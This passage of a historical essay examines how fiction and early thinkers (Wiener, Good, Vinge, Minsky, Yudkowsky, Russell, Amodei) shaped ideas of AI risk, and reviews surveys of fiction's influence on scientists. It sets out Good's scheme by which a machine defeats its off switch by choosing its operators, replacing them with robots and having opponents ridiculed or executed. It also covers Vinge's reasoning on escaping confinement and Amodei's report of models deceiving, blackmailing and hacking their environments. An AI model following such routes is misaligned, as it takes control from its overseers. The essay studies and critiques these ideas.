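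Bernardo Gonçalves reads the paragraph as satire of intellectuals in particular, who were happy for machines to replace clerks but thought their own work too exalted for a machine. The strongest evidence is a lecture Turing gave in London in 1947, in which he predicted that a computer would eventually take over the work of its "masters", who planned its programs, as well as the work of the "servants" who fed it cards. He added that the masters might protect their jobs by surrounding them with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". Turing came back to the pride of intellectuals in 1948, 1950 and 1951, so the radio remarks were part of a recurring theme.

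This explains the sentences about jobs very well but the sentence about control less well, because machines that take control take it from everybody, including the clerks. Gonçalves suggests that Turing hoped intelligent machines would help spread power more evenly, but it is hard to see how people would gain power from machines that had taken it.

Turing's joking tone does not show that he thought the prediction was false. In another broadcast in May 1951, he said that people might be able to keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that even then they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger remote but not astronomically remote, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He probably believed that machines might take over, didn't consider the matter urgent, and enjoyed annoying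 people with the idea.

### Wiener on speed, learning and badly chosen aims

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote about the danger at greater length and with less humor. In May 1960, *Science* published his *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which he adapted from a lecture. He begins with the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He says this belief had led many people to flatly deny Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

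Wiener admits that the machines of Butler's day were much less dangerous than those of 1960, because they provided only power, while the new ones also did some thinking and communicating. So he takes the prediction from Butler but defends it with evidence about computers.

He argues that people may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but may take much longer to understand it than the machine takes to do it. Their criticism will then be correct but too late to be useful. He compares this to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can react.

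Wiener argues that learning makes the problem worse, using the example of a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A simple game-playing machine scores each legal move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each multiplied by a weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also reviews its past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won.

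Suppose a game-playing machine counts a captured piece as 5 points and each extra square of mobility as 1. A move that captures a piece but gives up 3 squares scores 2, so the machine chooses it over a quiet move that gains 1 square and scores 1. If the machine learns from past games to count each square as 2 points, the capture scores −1 and the quiet move scores 2, so it makes the quiet move instead. Its programmer chose to count captures and mobility, but did not choose this preference and might not have expected it.

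Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers-playing machines could beat the person who had programmed them. He concludes that they "most definitely escape" from their maker's completely effective control. He is right that the programmer cannot foresee the machine's moves, but he exaggerates the loss of control, since a programmer who loses at checkers can still switch off the computer.

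The most important part of the article is about aims. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The program works perfectly, but its aim doesn't account for whether anyone will buy the bottles, and the owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The factory also shows how speed and a bad aim reinforce each other. If it makes 10,000 bottles a day, sells 6,000, and runs for 180 days before the owner notices, he has 720,000 unsold bottles. If the machinery runs twice as fast and sales stay the same, he has 2,520,000, three and a half times as many.

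His other example is a computer that decides when to start a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the computer may choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the nation.

Wiener also compares machines to slaves, and this is the weakest part of his case. He says that owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that nobody can be completely both, and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters. He adds that the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines become more intelligent. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, whereas the bottle factory ruins its owner without having any, so Wiener can make his argument about aims without the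 comparison.

### What the tales add

Apart from Butler's prediction, Wiener mentions no fiction until he has explained speed, learning and the war game. He then uses Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate delay. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the spell to stop the broom, he might have drowned before he found it.

Wiener uses "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, to illustrate a badly specified aim. A father wishes on a magic paw for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering the family £200. The father gets what he asked for, but he had not thought to add that his son should live.

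This only illustrates the argument, since the bottle factory example makes the same point without magic. Wiener's general principle comes from his own field, cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It holds that when two very different agencies work toward a common purpose but one has only an incomplete account of it, the results will be unsatisfactory. Wiener adds that if people also cannot intervene in time, they had better check beforehand that the machine's purpose is what they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

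The monkey's paw also makes literal obedience look more dangerous than it is. A holy man enchanted it to teach people not to defy fate, so a cruel outcome is to be expected. A machine that had to get £200 and had no information about the son's value might kill him if that were the easiest method, but it would have no reason to look for a method that killed him.

Another of Wiener's examples of literal-minded magic, a tale from the *Arabian Nights*, does not fit at all. A fisherman opens a jar and frees a genie who has sworn to kill whoever releases him. The genie isn't obeying anyone; he is angry after centuries in the jar, which makes him much closer to Čapek's robots.

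### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, whose checkers program was Wiener's main example, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces some of its central sentences. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote. He argued that a machine has no will, does not work by magic, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules. Samuel wrote that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

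Samuel answers the comparison with slaves well, since nothing in a checkers program resembles a slave's resentment. But he does not answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory. If the machine's intentions are exactly those its programmer specified, the programmer can still specify the wrong ones, which is what Wiener had asked his readers to worry about.

The phrase about subsidiary intentions is an even larger concession, because a subsidiary intention that a machine derives from its main one is very close to an instrumental goal. The programmer's rules may lead to such an intention, as they led the checkers machine to decline the piece, but that doesn't mean the programmer wanted it or would approve of it.

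Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory will is also too narrow. A calculation can surprise the person who set it up, without magic, because that person could not work through all of it in advance. Some people would also willingly accept that the will is an illusion. Butler's treatise had asked whether human feelings were anything more than chemistry, and Turing had treated the human mind as something a machine could simulate.

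Wiener therefore had the stronger argument about aims, although Samuel was right that Wiener had made the machines sound wilful. The fairy tales probably hurt Wiener's case, because they let Samuel dismiss the whole argument by saying that machines are not genies, although the argument did not depend on genies.

Samuel and Wiener seem not to have persuaded each other. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel described the subject as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he commented on an earlier paper in which Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, calling it level-headed on the whole and contrasting it with the 1960 article.

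### Wiener's golem

Wiener uses even more stories in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), which compares problems in cybernetics with problems in religion. He retells "The Monkey's Paw" at length and draws the rule that magic gives people "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expects automation to grant requests just as literally, especially when the machines can learn. When he returns to nuclear war games, he says that planners will ask for the £200 and forget to mention that the son should survive. By this point he uses the story as shorthand for the danger, but he still does not base his argument on it.

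In a passage on people he calls gadget worshipers, Wiener describes a powerful man who is tired of human subordinates and delighted to find mechanical ones that are efficient, dependable and never talk back. He cites Čapek's *R.U.R.* for its depiction of such subordinates rather than for their revolt. He warns that such a man will get exactly the servants he wants, and that none of them will question a bad order. He adds that people also like machines because they can blame them for terrible decisions.

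Wiener calls the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague. The golem interests him mainly as a case of a creature making something in its own image, and he does not tell the story in which it runs amok. Although he also cites *R.U.R.* and a tale of a vengeful genie, he was much more worried about obedient machines and careless owners than about a robot rebellion.

Wiener's remedies are ordinary engineering and came from none of the stories. He would not want to ride in an automatically steered car unless it had a handle for taking over. He suggests that a translating machine should offer several versions of a sentence and leave a human expert to choose, and that a diagnostic machine should help the doctor without completing the diagnosis. He also warns against relying too much on failsafe devices, because they protect only against dangers that someone has thought of. An engineer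 can design a pump to empty itself rather than explode, but only after someone has recognized that it might explode.

### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described runaway self-improvement in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. IBM printed the lecture as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Almost all of it concerns artificial nerve cells, but on the last page Good says that once a machine is good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can use it to design a better one. He predicts that an "explosion" will then occur and that machines will solve all the problems of science and technology.

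He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings," he wrote, but he did not say how. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a range of about 13 to 30. The paper's 25 references cover subjects such as neurons and statistics, and none is to fiction.

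*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the better-known version of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

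The first step follows from the definition, but the explosion also depends on how long each improvement takes. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten redesigns take just under four years. If each later one instead takes twice as long as the one before, ten take 2,046 years. Good does not say why he expects something like the first pattern.

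The proviso about docility is also strange because it relies on people being able to ask the machine how to control it, and a machine that was not docile could give them bad advice.

Immediately after the proviso, Good remarks that it is curious how seldom anyone makes "this point" outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. "This point" could mean the last invention, the need for control, or both. He was right that few scientific papers had discussed either, but Wiener had discussed control in *Science* five years earlier.

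Good's remark shows that he knew and respected such stories, but not that he got the idea from them. His reference list contains no fiction, and the three works he cites on the intelligence explosion are all his own: a 1951 book review, the IBM lecture, and a 1962 essay called "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence".

Good uses only one story, and it supplies an objection to his argument. He spends two sentences on it and doesn't name it or its author. In the story, a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. F-1, in Campbell's "The Last Evolution", does the opposite. Good replies that even a selfish machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognize it.

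But Good's references are a poor guide to what influenced him. The 1965 list also omits Turing and Wiener, although Good had worked with Turing and mentions in the 1959 paper something Wiener had told him. He could have met the idea of runaway improvement in a magazine, through a colleague, or in the work of the mathematician John von Neumann. In lectures given in 1949, which lukeprog quotes, von Neumann said that automata below a critical size can only produce simpler automata, while above that size the process can become "explosive". Good used the words "explosion" and "critical size" on the same page in 1959. This resemblance suggests the influence of von Neumann or nuclear physics more than Campbell, but doesn't establish it.

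### The off switch

Good made his most detailed argument about control in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and proposed that someone start an association to deal with the dangers. He hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

Some people had suggested that operators stand ready to turn off the power. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good explains how a machine could get around the operators.

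1. The machine recommends who should operate it. It asks for good pay for them, and chooses older men who are not worried about losing their jobs.
2. It replaces these operators with robots, so that no person can switch it off.
3. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites who broke textile machinery in the early nineteenth century.
4. If ridicule is not enough, it has them imprisoned or executed.

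Good concludes that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

Good's objection to relying on an off switch differs from Wiener's. Wiener thought that people might not know in time that they should use it. In Good's account they might know, but the machine has already decided who stands next to the switch. It can take the first steps without force, by giving reasonable-sounding advice to officials who are used to taking it.

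Good's scheme of appointing friendly operators resembles Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which the Machines quietly move their opponents out of important positions. By 1970 Good had advised on *2001*, in which HAL resists disconnection. Either story could have influenced him, but the passage mentions neither, and anyone who had worked in a large organization could have thought of the same scheme. Without a citation or a statement from Good, the resemblance does not establish influence.

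Good does not explain why the machine would object to being switched off. His comparison with politicians may have made an explanation seem unnecessary, since readers already understand why politicians want to stay in office. A machine would have to have either an instrumental reason, such as Calvin's argument that the Machines must survive because humanity needs them, or a built-in drive to stay on.

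Good also considered what would happen if machines replaced people altogether. Their society might continue in complex and interesting ways, but if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would be aware of it. Eliot had imagined the same outcome in 1879, but Good tried to put a value on it. He thought that many human societies, with a few people in luxury and most in misery, had a value below zero. A world of unconscious machines would have a value of zero, so he considered it preferable to those societies.

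### Engelberger and the factory robot

The American engineer Joseph Engelberger read Asimov's robot stories as a student at Columbia University and later credited them with his interest in robots. In 1956 he met the inventor George Devol at a cocktail party, and the two went into business together. Their first industrial robot, the Unimate, went into service in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it handled hot metal castings. Asimov later wrote the foreword to Engelberger's book *Robotics in Practice* (1980).

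Engelberger's own testimony documents the influence of fiction better than anything in Good's papers does. Fiction made him want to build robots. Asimov had insisted that robots were products designed by engineers, which suited Engelberger, an engineer looking for something to make. He might have gone into automation without Asimov, and many people read the same stories and never built anything.

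The design did not come from the stories. Devol had applied for a patent on a programmable machine for moving objects in 1954, two years before he met Engelberger. The Unimate was a heavy arm that repeated a stored series of movements. It could not have followed the Three Laws, because it could not recognize a human being. It was more like Bannadonna's bell-striker than Speedy, and, like the bell-striker, it could have hit a worker who stood in its path.

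## What later AI researchers took from fiction: writings, interviews and citation counts

Engelberger was one engineer describing his own life. There is more evidence about later researchers, because several wrote about fiction at length, and other scholars have interviewed scientists, surveyed them and counted the stories they mention in papers. Fiction could have influenced their choice of career, their research questions or their beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Each of these influences needs separate evidence, since someone might become a roboticist because of Asimov but get all their opinions about risk from colleagues.

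### Minsky's afterword to *True Names*

In 1981 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, published *True Names*, a novella about hackers who meet in a simulated world and hide their real names from the government and from one another. One of them, the Mailman, communicates only by teletype and turns out to be a government security program that its makers had abandoned but left running.

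In his afterword, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, Marvin Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing detailed instructions for computers. They would express their intentions in words, gestures or examples, and enormous programs would write the code. He saw three risks in this.

1. People who leave the choice of method to a servant may find out too late that it misunderstood their goals. The more methods they allow, the greater the danger.
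2. People deceive themselves about what they want. They imagine that they have clear wishes and only have trouble expressing them, but their wishes are mixed and conflicting.
3. People will be tempted to build programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful. It would then take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for the programs to put their own goals first.

Minsky illustrates the first risk with Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", two of which Wiener had already used. The second risk undermines Wiener's advice to check a machine's purpose beforehand, because people may not have a settled purpose to check it against. Minsky thinks anyone offered three wishes would be tempted to use the first to ask what they want most.

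For the third risk, he cites Williamson's humanoids, Colossus, HAL and the Mailman. He describes the last two rather loosely. His HAL decides that people cannot properly appreciate the mission they have given it, but Clarke and Kubrick explain HAL differently. His Mailman has ambitions of its own, although Vinge gives the program a history. He also gets the initials of *Colossus*'s author wrong. He was probably working from memory and looking for examples of a conclusion he had already reached. Besides, almost anyone writing an afterword to a novel would mention other novels.

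The argument depends partly on the stories, however. Minsky never explains how a careless design would give a program goals that compete with its owner's. Readers can look only to the four plots for an explanation, and each plot gives a different mechanism.

The influence of *True Names* on ideas about network policy is better documented than its influence on AI research. Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, reports that many veterans of the early internet credit the novella with shaping their views on questions such as whether to allow anonymity. They apparently paid more attention to the hackers' need to hide their identities than to the Mailman, the story's AI.

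### Vinge as scientist and storyteller

In 1993 Vinge presented the idea of the singularity to a symposium sponsored by NASA. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines it as the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and old ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come about through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

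Vinge quotes Good's account of the intelligence explosion and complains that Good did not follow it to its most disturbing consequence. Vinge writes that a machine that intelligent would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

He rejects two ways of keeping control, one of which is confining the machine. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of planning by the prisoner would take the captors a little over five minutes, so he thinks the prisoner would surely find a way out. But the prisoner would have to wait almost four months for a reply that took a captor ten seconds, so speed would help much less with any plan that involved persuading a captor.

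The other way to control a machine is to build rules into its mind. Vinge thinks that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous version. This objection applies even to perfect rules, since a competitor can leave them out, whereas the failures in Asimov's stories come from flaws in the rules.

Vinge is unusually open about fiction in the essay's bibliography. The twelve numbered references are all nonfiction, but Vinge adds a list of eighteen other sources, ten of which are novels or stories, including two of his own and Asimov's "Runaround". He documents his sources in fiction much better than Good did, but he relies on Good and von Neumann when he argues for the runaway itself.

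In one passage, Vinge uses fiction writing as a kind of evidence. He says writers who try to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set unimaginable changes millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations led to something unknowable quite soon. Vinge presumably experienced this himself. But writers may also get stuck because it is hard to write convincing dialogue for a character far cleverer than they are, which would be equally hard whether the singularity was thirty years away or impossible.

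### Yudkowsky's warning against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has worked on the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thought stories did the subject a great deal of harm. He coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's page of that name. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) reports that when he tried to introduce someone to advanced AI, their first response more than half the time was to mention *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov.

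His first objection is that writers select events because they make a good story. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more likely than a war in which human heroes beat the robots, but said it would not be much fun to watch.

An author also has to commit to details, so correcting for the love of exciting endings would not be enough. A forecaster can list several possibilities and give each a probability. Yudkowsky parodies a novelist who tries this, whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. No one could read such a book, so the author picks one version of everything. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is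 only about 11 per cent, but the audience remembers the plot as a single thing.

Yudkowsky also argues that asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* skips the step that requires most of the evidence, which is finding an idea worth considering. Confirming the idea requires comparatively little. Each answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number of possibilities, so twenty answers can pick out one possibility in about a million, and the first eighteen leave only four.

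He argues that when people discuss building a clever AI, they cite the nuclear war in *The Terminator* as if it were an example from history. He doesn't accuse them of believing the films, and nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the series. But the film also usually leads them to discuss who would win a war before anyone has asked whether there would be one.

The best evidence in the essay is a mistake Yudkowsky made himself, when he and another person who thought seriously about AI briefly treated a novel as data. The other person had argued that Vinge must not expect brain-computer interfaces to make people much more intelligent, because the most advanced traveller in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities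 of a fictional person.

His conclusion that authors' imaginations mainly stop people from using their own is harder to accept, because some stories contain an argument that readers can check without trusting the author. The loophole in "Little Lost Robot" follows from the wording of the shortened First Law, whether or not anybody ever builds such a robot. Readers can learn from the story that the loophole exists, though not how likely a robot is to use it.

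The warning applies equally to people who dismiss a risk because it sounds like a film, since *The Terminator* is not evidence either way about whether machines will attack people.

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both used invented or traditional tales, though their arguments don't rest on them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them and put off working out how to tame it. He leaves the fable unfinished, so it has no ending that a reader could mistake for a finding.

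Russell's 2014 essay "Of Myths and Moonshine" makes the mathematical point that a system optimising some quantities will often push the ones left out of its objective to extreme values. A car whose only objective is to finish a trip quickly, for example, will drive as fast as it can, because nothing in its objective refers to the passengers. Russell compares this with the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. Like Wiener, whose work he has often quoted, he uses the tales as familiar names for a problem he has already explained. He rejects the film version in which a machine becomes conscious and turns spiteful, since a machine could do the damage just by being good at making decisions.

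Russell has used new fiction to persuade people. In 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny armed drones, and appeared at the end to tell viewers that the technology was close.

### What the heads of AI companies say

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. It opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer is asked what single question she would put to an alien civilization. She says she would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei writes that his mind keeps going back to this scene, and he took his title from it.

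He heads the section on AI systems that act against their makers with HAL's line "I'm sorry, Dave", but his reasons for worrying come from elsewhere. Amodei points to behavior that developers have seen in real models during the last few years, including deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking the software they were working in. He considers it unproven that a powerful AI will inevitably seek power, and says that people who do not build such systems underestimate how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. By stories he means theoretical arguments, but his complaint is close to the one Yudkowsky made about films. (Amodei also thinks that stories about rebellious AI might affect models trained on them, which is a different kind of influence.)

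In the same essay Amodei criticises people who, in 2023 and 2024, warned about AI in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei had himself just quoted *Contact*, and added that any plain description of powerful AI will sound like science fiction. Amodei can answer that he was criticising sensational warnings and used the film only to introduce a question. But Mowshowitz is right that a warning is not flawed merely because it sounds like science fiction.

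Earlier remarks by company heads are mostly about more attractive futures. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei discusses *The Player of Games* by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks. Banks's Culture is a rich and tolerant society in which people live alongside immensely capable AIs. Amodei was mainly interested in the Culture's human values, and in how one of its players beats a brutal empire at the game the empire uses to choose its rulers. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX named its landing ships after spaceships in Banks's novels. Like the name of the Golem Aleph computer, these names show little more than that somebody had read the books.

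In May 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted the word "her" as his company introduced a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with the voice of his computer's operating system. Altman clearly saw a likeness between the film and his product, but his post does not establish that OpenAI built the product because of the film. The post also does not mention the film's ending, in which the operating system develops interests of its own and leaves with others of its kind.

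These statements are first-hand, but executives make them in public and have something to sell. A company head frightened by *Colossus* might well prefer to talk about Banks's friendlier machines.

### Chiang's objection

Ted Chiang, an American science fiction writer, has a different explanation of why technology executives fear AI. He thinks they have in mind companies like their own. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries, keeps improving itself and eventually covers the Earth with strawberry fields.

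Chiang argues that technology start-ups already behave like this, pursuing one goal at any cost, growing exponentially and destroying competitors. He says one could just as reasonably imagine a superintelligence that spent all its time proving theorems, but "when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence", it imagines unrestrained capitalism. He thinks the fears are probably sincere, and calls the imagined AI a devil that Silicon Valley has unconsciously made in its own image. He would rather people worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

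Chiang also finds the strawberry machine implausible because it can solve problems no human can, yet can't step back and ask whether its plan is a good idea, as most adults have done. He calls this ability insight, and argues that corporations lack it because capitalism rewards the people in charge for replacing their own judgment with the market's.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied the following month in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018). He agrees that corporations and hypothetical AIs resemble each other, because both optimise for one thing and ignore everything else people value. But he denies that this counts against the risk, since stars resemble fusion power plants and nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. He then shows how easy it is to find projection anywhere by suggesting that Einstein imagined stars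 that suck in everything around them because he was himself a superstar who drew funding away from the humanities.

Alexander also argues that the modern version of the worry came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and that technology executives took it up later. The earlier history supports him, since Wiener and Good described machines with badly chosen or dangerous aims long before any of the companies Chiang names existed.

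That history also partly supports Chiang, however. Wiener's bottle factory and the robot company in *R.U.R.* show that writers associated machines with companies well before Silicon Valley did. They may have done so because companies were the most familiar example of a powerful thing with a narrow aim, but that would only explain why they made the comparison, not show that it is false.

Chiang's point about insight deserves a fuller answer than Alexander gives. Chiang in effect claims that a sufficiently intelligent machine would behave like Lem's GOLEM XIV. But a machine could reflect on its plan, understand that people would hate the strawberry fields, and carry on, because nothing in its goal refers to what people hate. Chiang could rule this out only by showing that understanding a goal's effects on others changes the goal, which he doesn't try to do.

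Ted Chiang has since argued about the technology more directly. Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* summarises an article in which he attacks the assumptions behind the intelligence explosion. In his interview with Klein, he said that most fears about technology are about "how capitalism will use technology". He may well be right about most people, but I. J. Good's fears were not about capitalism.

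### Careers

Much of the systematic evidence is about careers. Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty British AI researchers for *What AI researchers read*. Dillon's *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (2022) gives some of their answers. One researcher said that Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on their wanting to work in cognitive robotics and become a real Susan Calvin.

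Dillon also found that fiction helps hold the profession together. Two common areas at a major British AI research centre are named after Asimov and Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon worries that shared reading could exclude people, especially if most of it is by white Anglo-American men.

*Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, a 2009 conference paper by Fleischmann and Templeton, describes fourteen interviews at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The two researchers separately went through the interviews line by line, listing whatever had influenced people's careers, then combined their lists into ten groups. The groups included science fiction, the space programme, schooling, the job market, family and luck. Fleischmann and Templeton warn that people often cannot separate the many things that influenced a decision they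 made when young.

Small interview studies can show that fiction influenced some people, but not how many. Nobody seems to have done a large survey of AI researchers on this, so the nearest comparison is with astronomers. For *Evidencing the Interaction between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, Stanway (2022) put up a poster at Britain's National Astronomy Meeting and invited people to place a sticker on a chart to show how much they liked or disliked science fiction and how much they felt it had influenced their career or life choices. Of 239 respondents, 93 per cent liked science fiction and 69 per cent said it had influenced them.

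Boissier later asked French astronomers similar questions through an online form and received 110 answers (*On the links between Astronomy, Astronomers and Science Fiction*, 2024).

| Answer | Britain (Stanway) | France (Boissier) |
|---|---|---|
| Likes science fiction, influenced by it | 66% | 46% |
| Likes it, not influenced | 27% | 42% |
| Dislikes it, not influenced | 4% | 12% |
| Dislikes it, influenced | 3% | 0% |

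French astronomers like science fiction nearly as much as British ones but report much less influence. Boissier suspects this is because the French do not take the genre seriously. If so, the answers partly reflect how willing people are to admit to an influence, and the British figure could just as easily be too high as the French one too low. The two surveys also used different scales and ways of collecting answers.

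Stanway acknowledges weaknesses in her method. Nobody watched the poster, people had no particular reason to answer seriously, and the words printed on the chart affected where they put their stickers. The poster was about science fiction, so it may have attracted fans. Only 239 of the 643 people at the meeting responded. The true share influenced by fiction would be 26 per cent if none of the others had been influenced, and 88 per cent if all of them had. She thinks most non-respondents never saw the poster, which was one of about 180 in a crowded hall. That would make her figure more representative than these limits suggest.

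A bigger problem is that an interest in science may have led people to the fiction, rather than the reverse. In a smaller survey of her own department, Stanway found several astronomers whose interest in science had come first, and others who said that moon landings or television documentaries had affected them more than any story. She also cites Lindy Orthia's survey of 575 people interested in both science and the television series *Doctor Who*, in which at least three quarters said the programme had not affected their education or career. That question covered only one series, and most respondents were not working scientists, so the result does not contradict Stanway's findings. But a survey of astronomers leaves out people who loved the same books and chose other careers. It can show that many scientists remember fiction as a motive, which is believable, but not how many more people became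 scientists because of fiction.

### Research questions

According to Dillon, claims that a story directly produced an invention are rare and often wrong. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to *Wireless World*, though people commonly credit his fiction. A better example of direct influence is the space elevator, a cable from the ground into orbit, in one of his novels. It led Minsky to spend six months with scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design a way of hauling things into space.

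The interviews mostly describe smaller effects. One researcher, whose team was already working on network technology when *Neuromancer* came out, said the novel did not supply their ideas but made them want a cooler interface. Another, who studies how computers can deal with emotion, said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behavior.

Interviews depend on memory, but researchers can avoid this by using documents from the time. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, did so for Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and concluded that literature had influenced his life and work. Studying Simon alone took a dissertation, and the method works only for people who kept their papers.

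Citation counts cover far more researchers in much less depth. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature*, by Jordan and colleagues, counts 175 mentions of science fiction in 83 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction. Of these papers, 51 mention it only once. The three papers with the most mentions account for 32 of the 175, and one of them records a 1992 panel where Vinge spoke. A sizeable share of the total therefore comes from a few people who were discussing science fiction itself.

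Researchers in this field have sometimes studied fiction itself. *Doraemon's Gadget Lab* (2025) lists several examples, including an analysis of 340 science fiction films for ideas about shape-changing devices. In robotics, *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) uses more than 650 works, among them *R.U.R.* and "Little Lost Robot", to try to improve how robots behave. These projects depended on the stories, but they come from a small group who chose to study fiction, so they provide little evidence of whether it influenced colleagues who design chips.

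Jordan (2019), in *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, searched more broadly, looking for the words "science fiction" anywhere in the text of publications in the digital library of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. After filtering, 1,647 publications remained. Jordan coded a random 500 of them on ten variables, such as the type of paper and which authors, films and characters it named. As a check, a second person also coded 125 papers on the two variables that needed the most judgment, the type of paper and the reason for mentioning science fiction.

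Jordan concludes that science fiction is a niche topic in computer science. It comes up mainly in opinion pieces, though mentions spread to other kinds of paper over time. Authors most often cite it as a source of inspiration or new ideas. They refer to films more than to books, and repeatedly mention Asimov, Clarke, *Neuromancer*, *Star Trek*, *Star Wars*, and *2001* and its computer HAL.

With a sample of 500 out of 1,647, chance alone should rarely move a percentage by more than about four points. The search is a more serious limitation because it finds every passing use of the phrase but misses papers that discuss HAL at length without using it. Opinion pieces may also dominate partly because technical papers offer few opportunities to discuss television.

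Scholars mention fiction much more often when their subject does not exist yet. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) covers writing on whether artificial beings deserve moral consideration, and "science fiction" appears in 101 of the works examined, or 37.4 per cent. One philosopher justified an article on robot servants partly by pointing out how common they are in popular culture. These scholars had no real conscious robots to study and few other places to find examples, so fiction probably affected which questions they asked, though this does not show where their answers came from.

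### Beliefs about risk

If stories of rebellion had made AI researchers afraid of their own machines, their papers might show it. In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019) searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for eighteen famous fictional robots. They chose the robots from films represented in Carnegie Mellon University's Robot Hall of Fame and from a list made by users of the Internet Movie Database.

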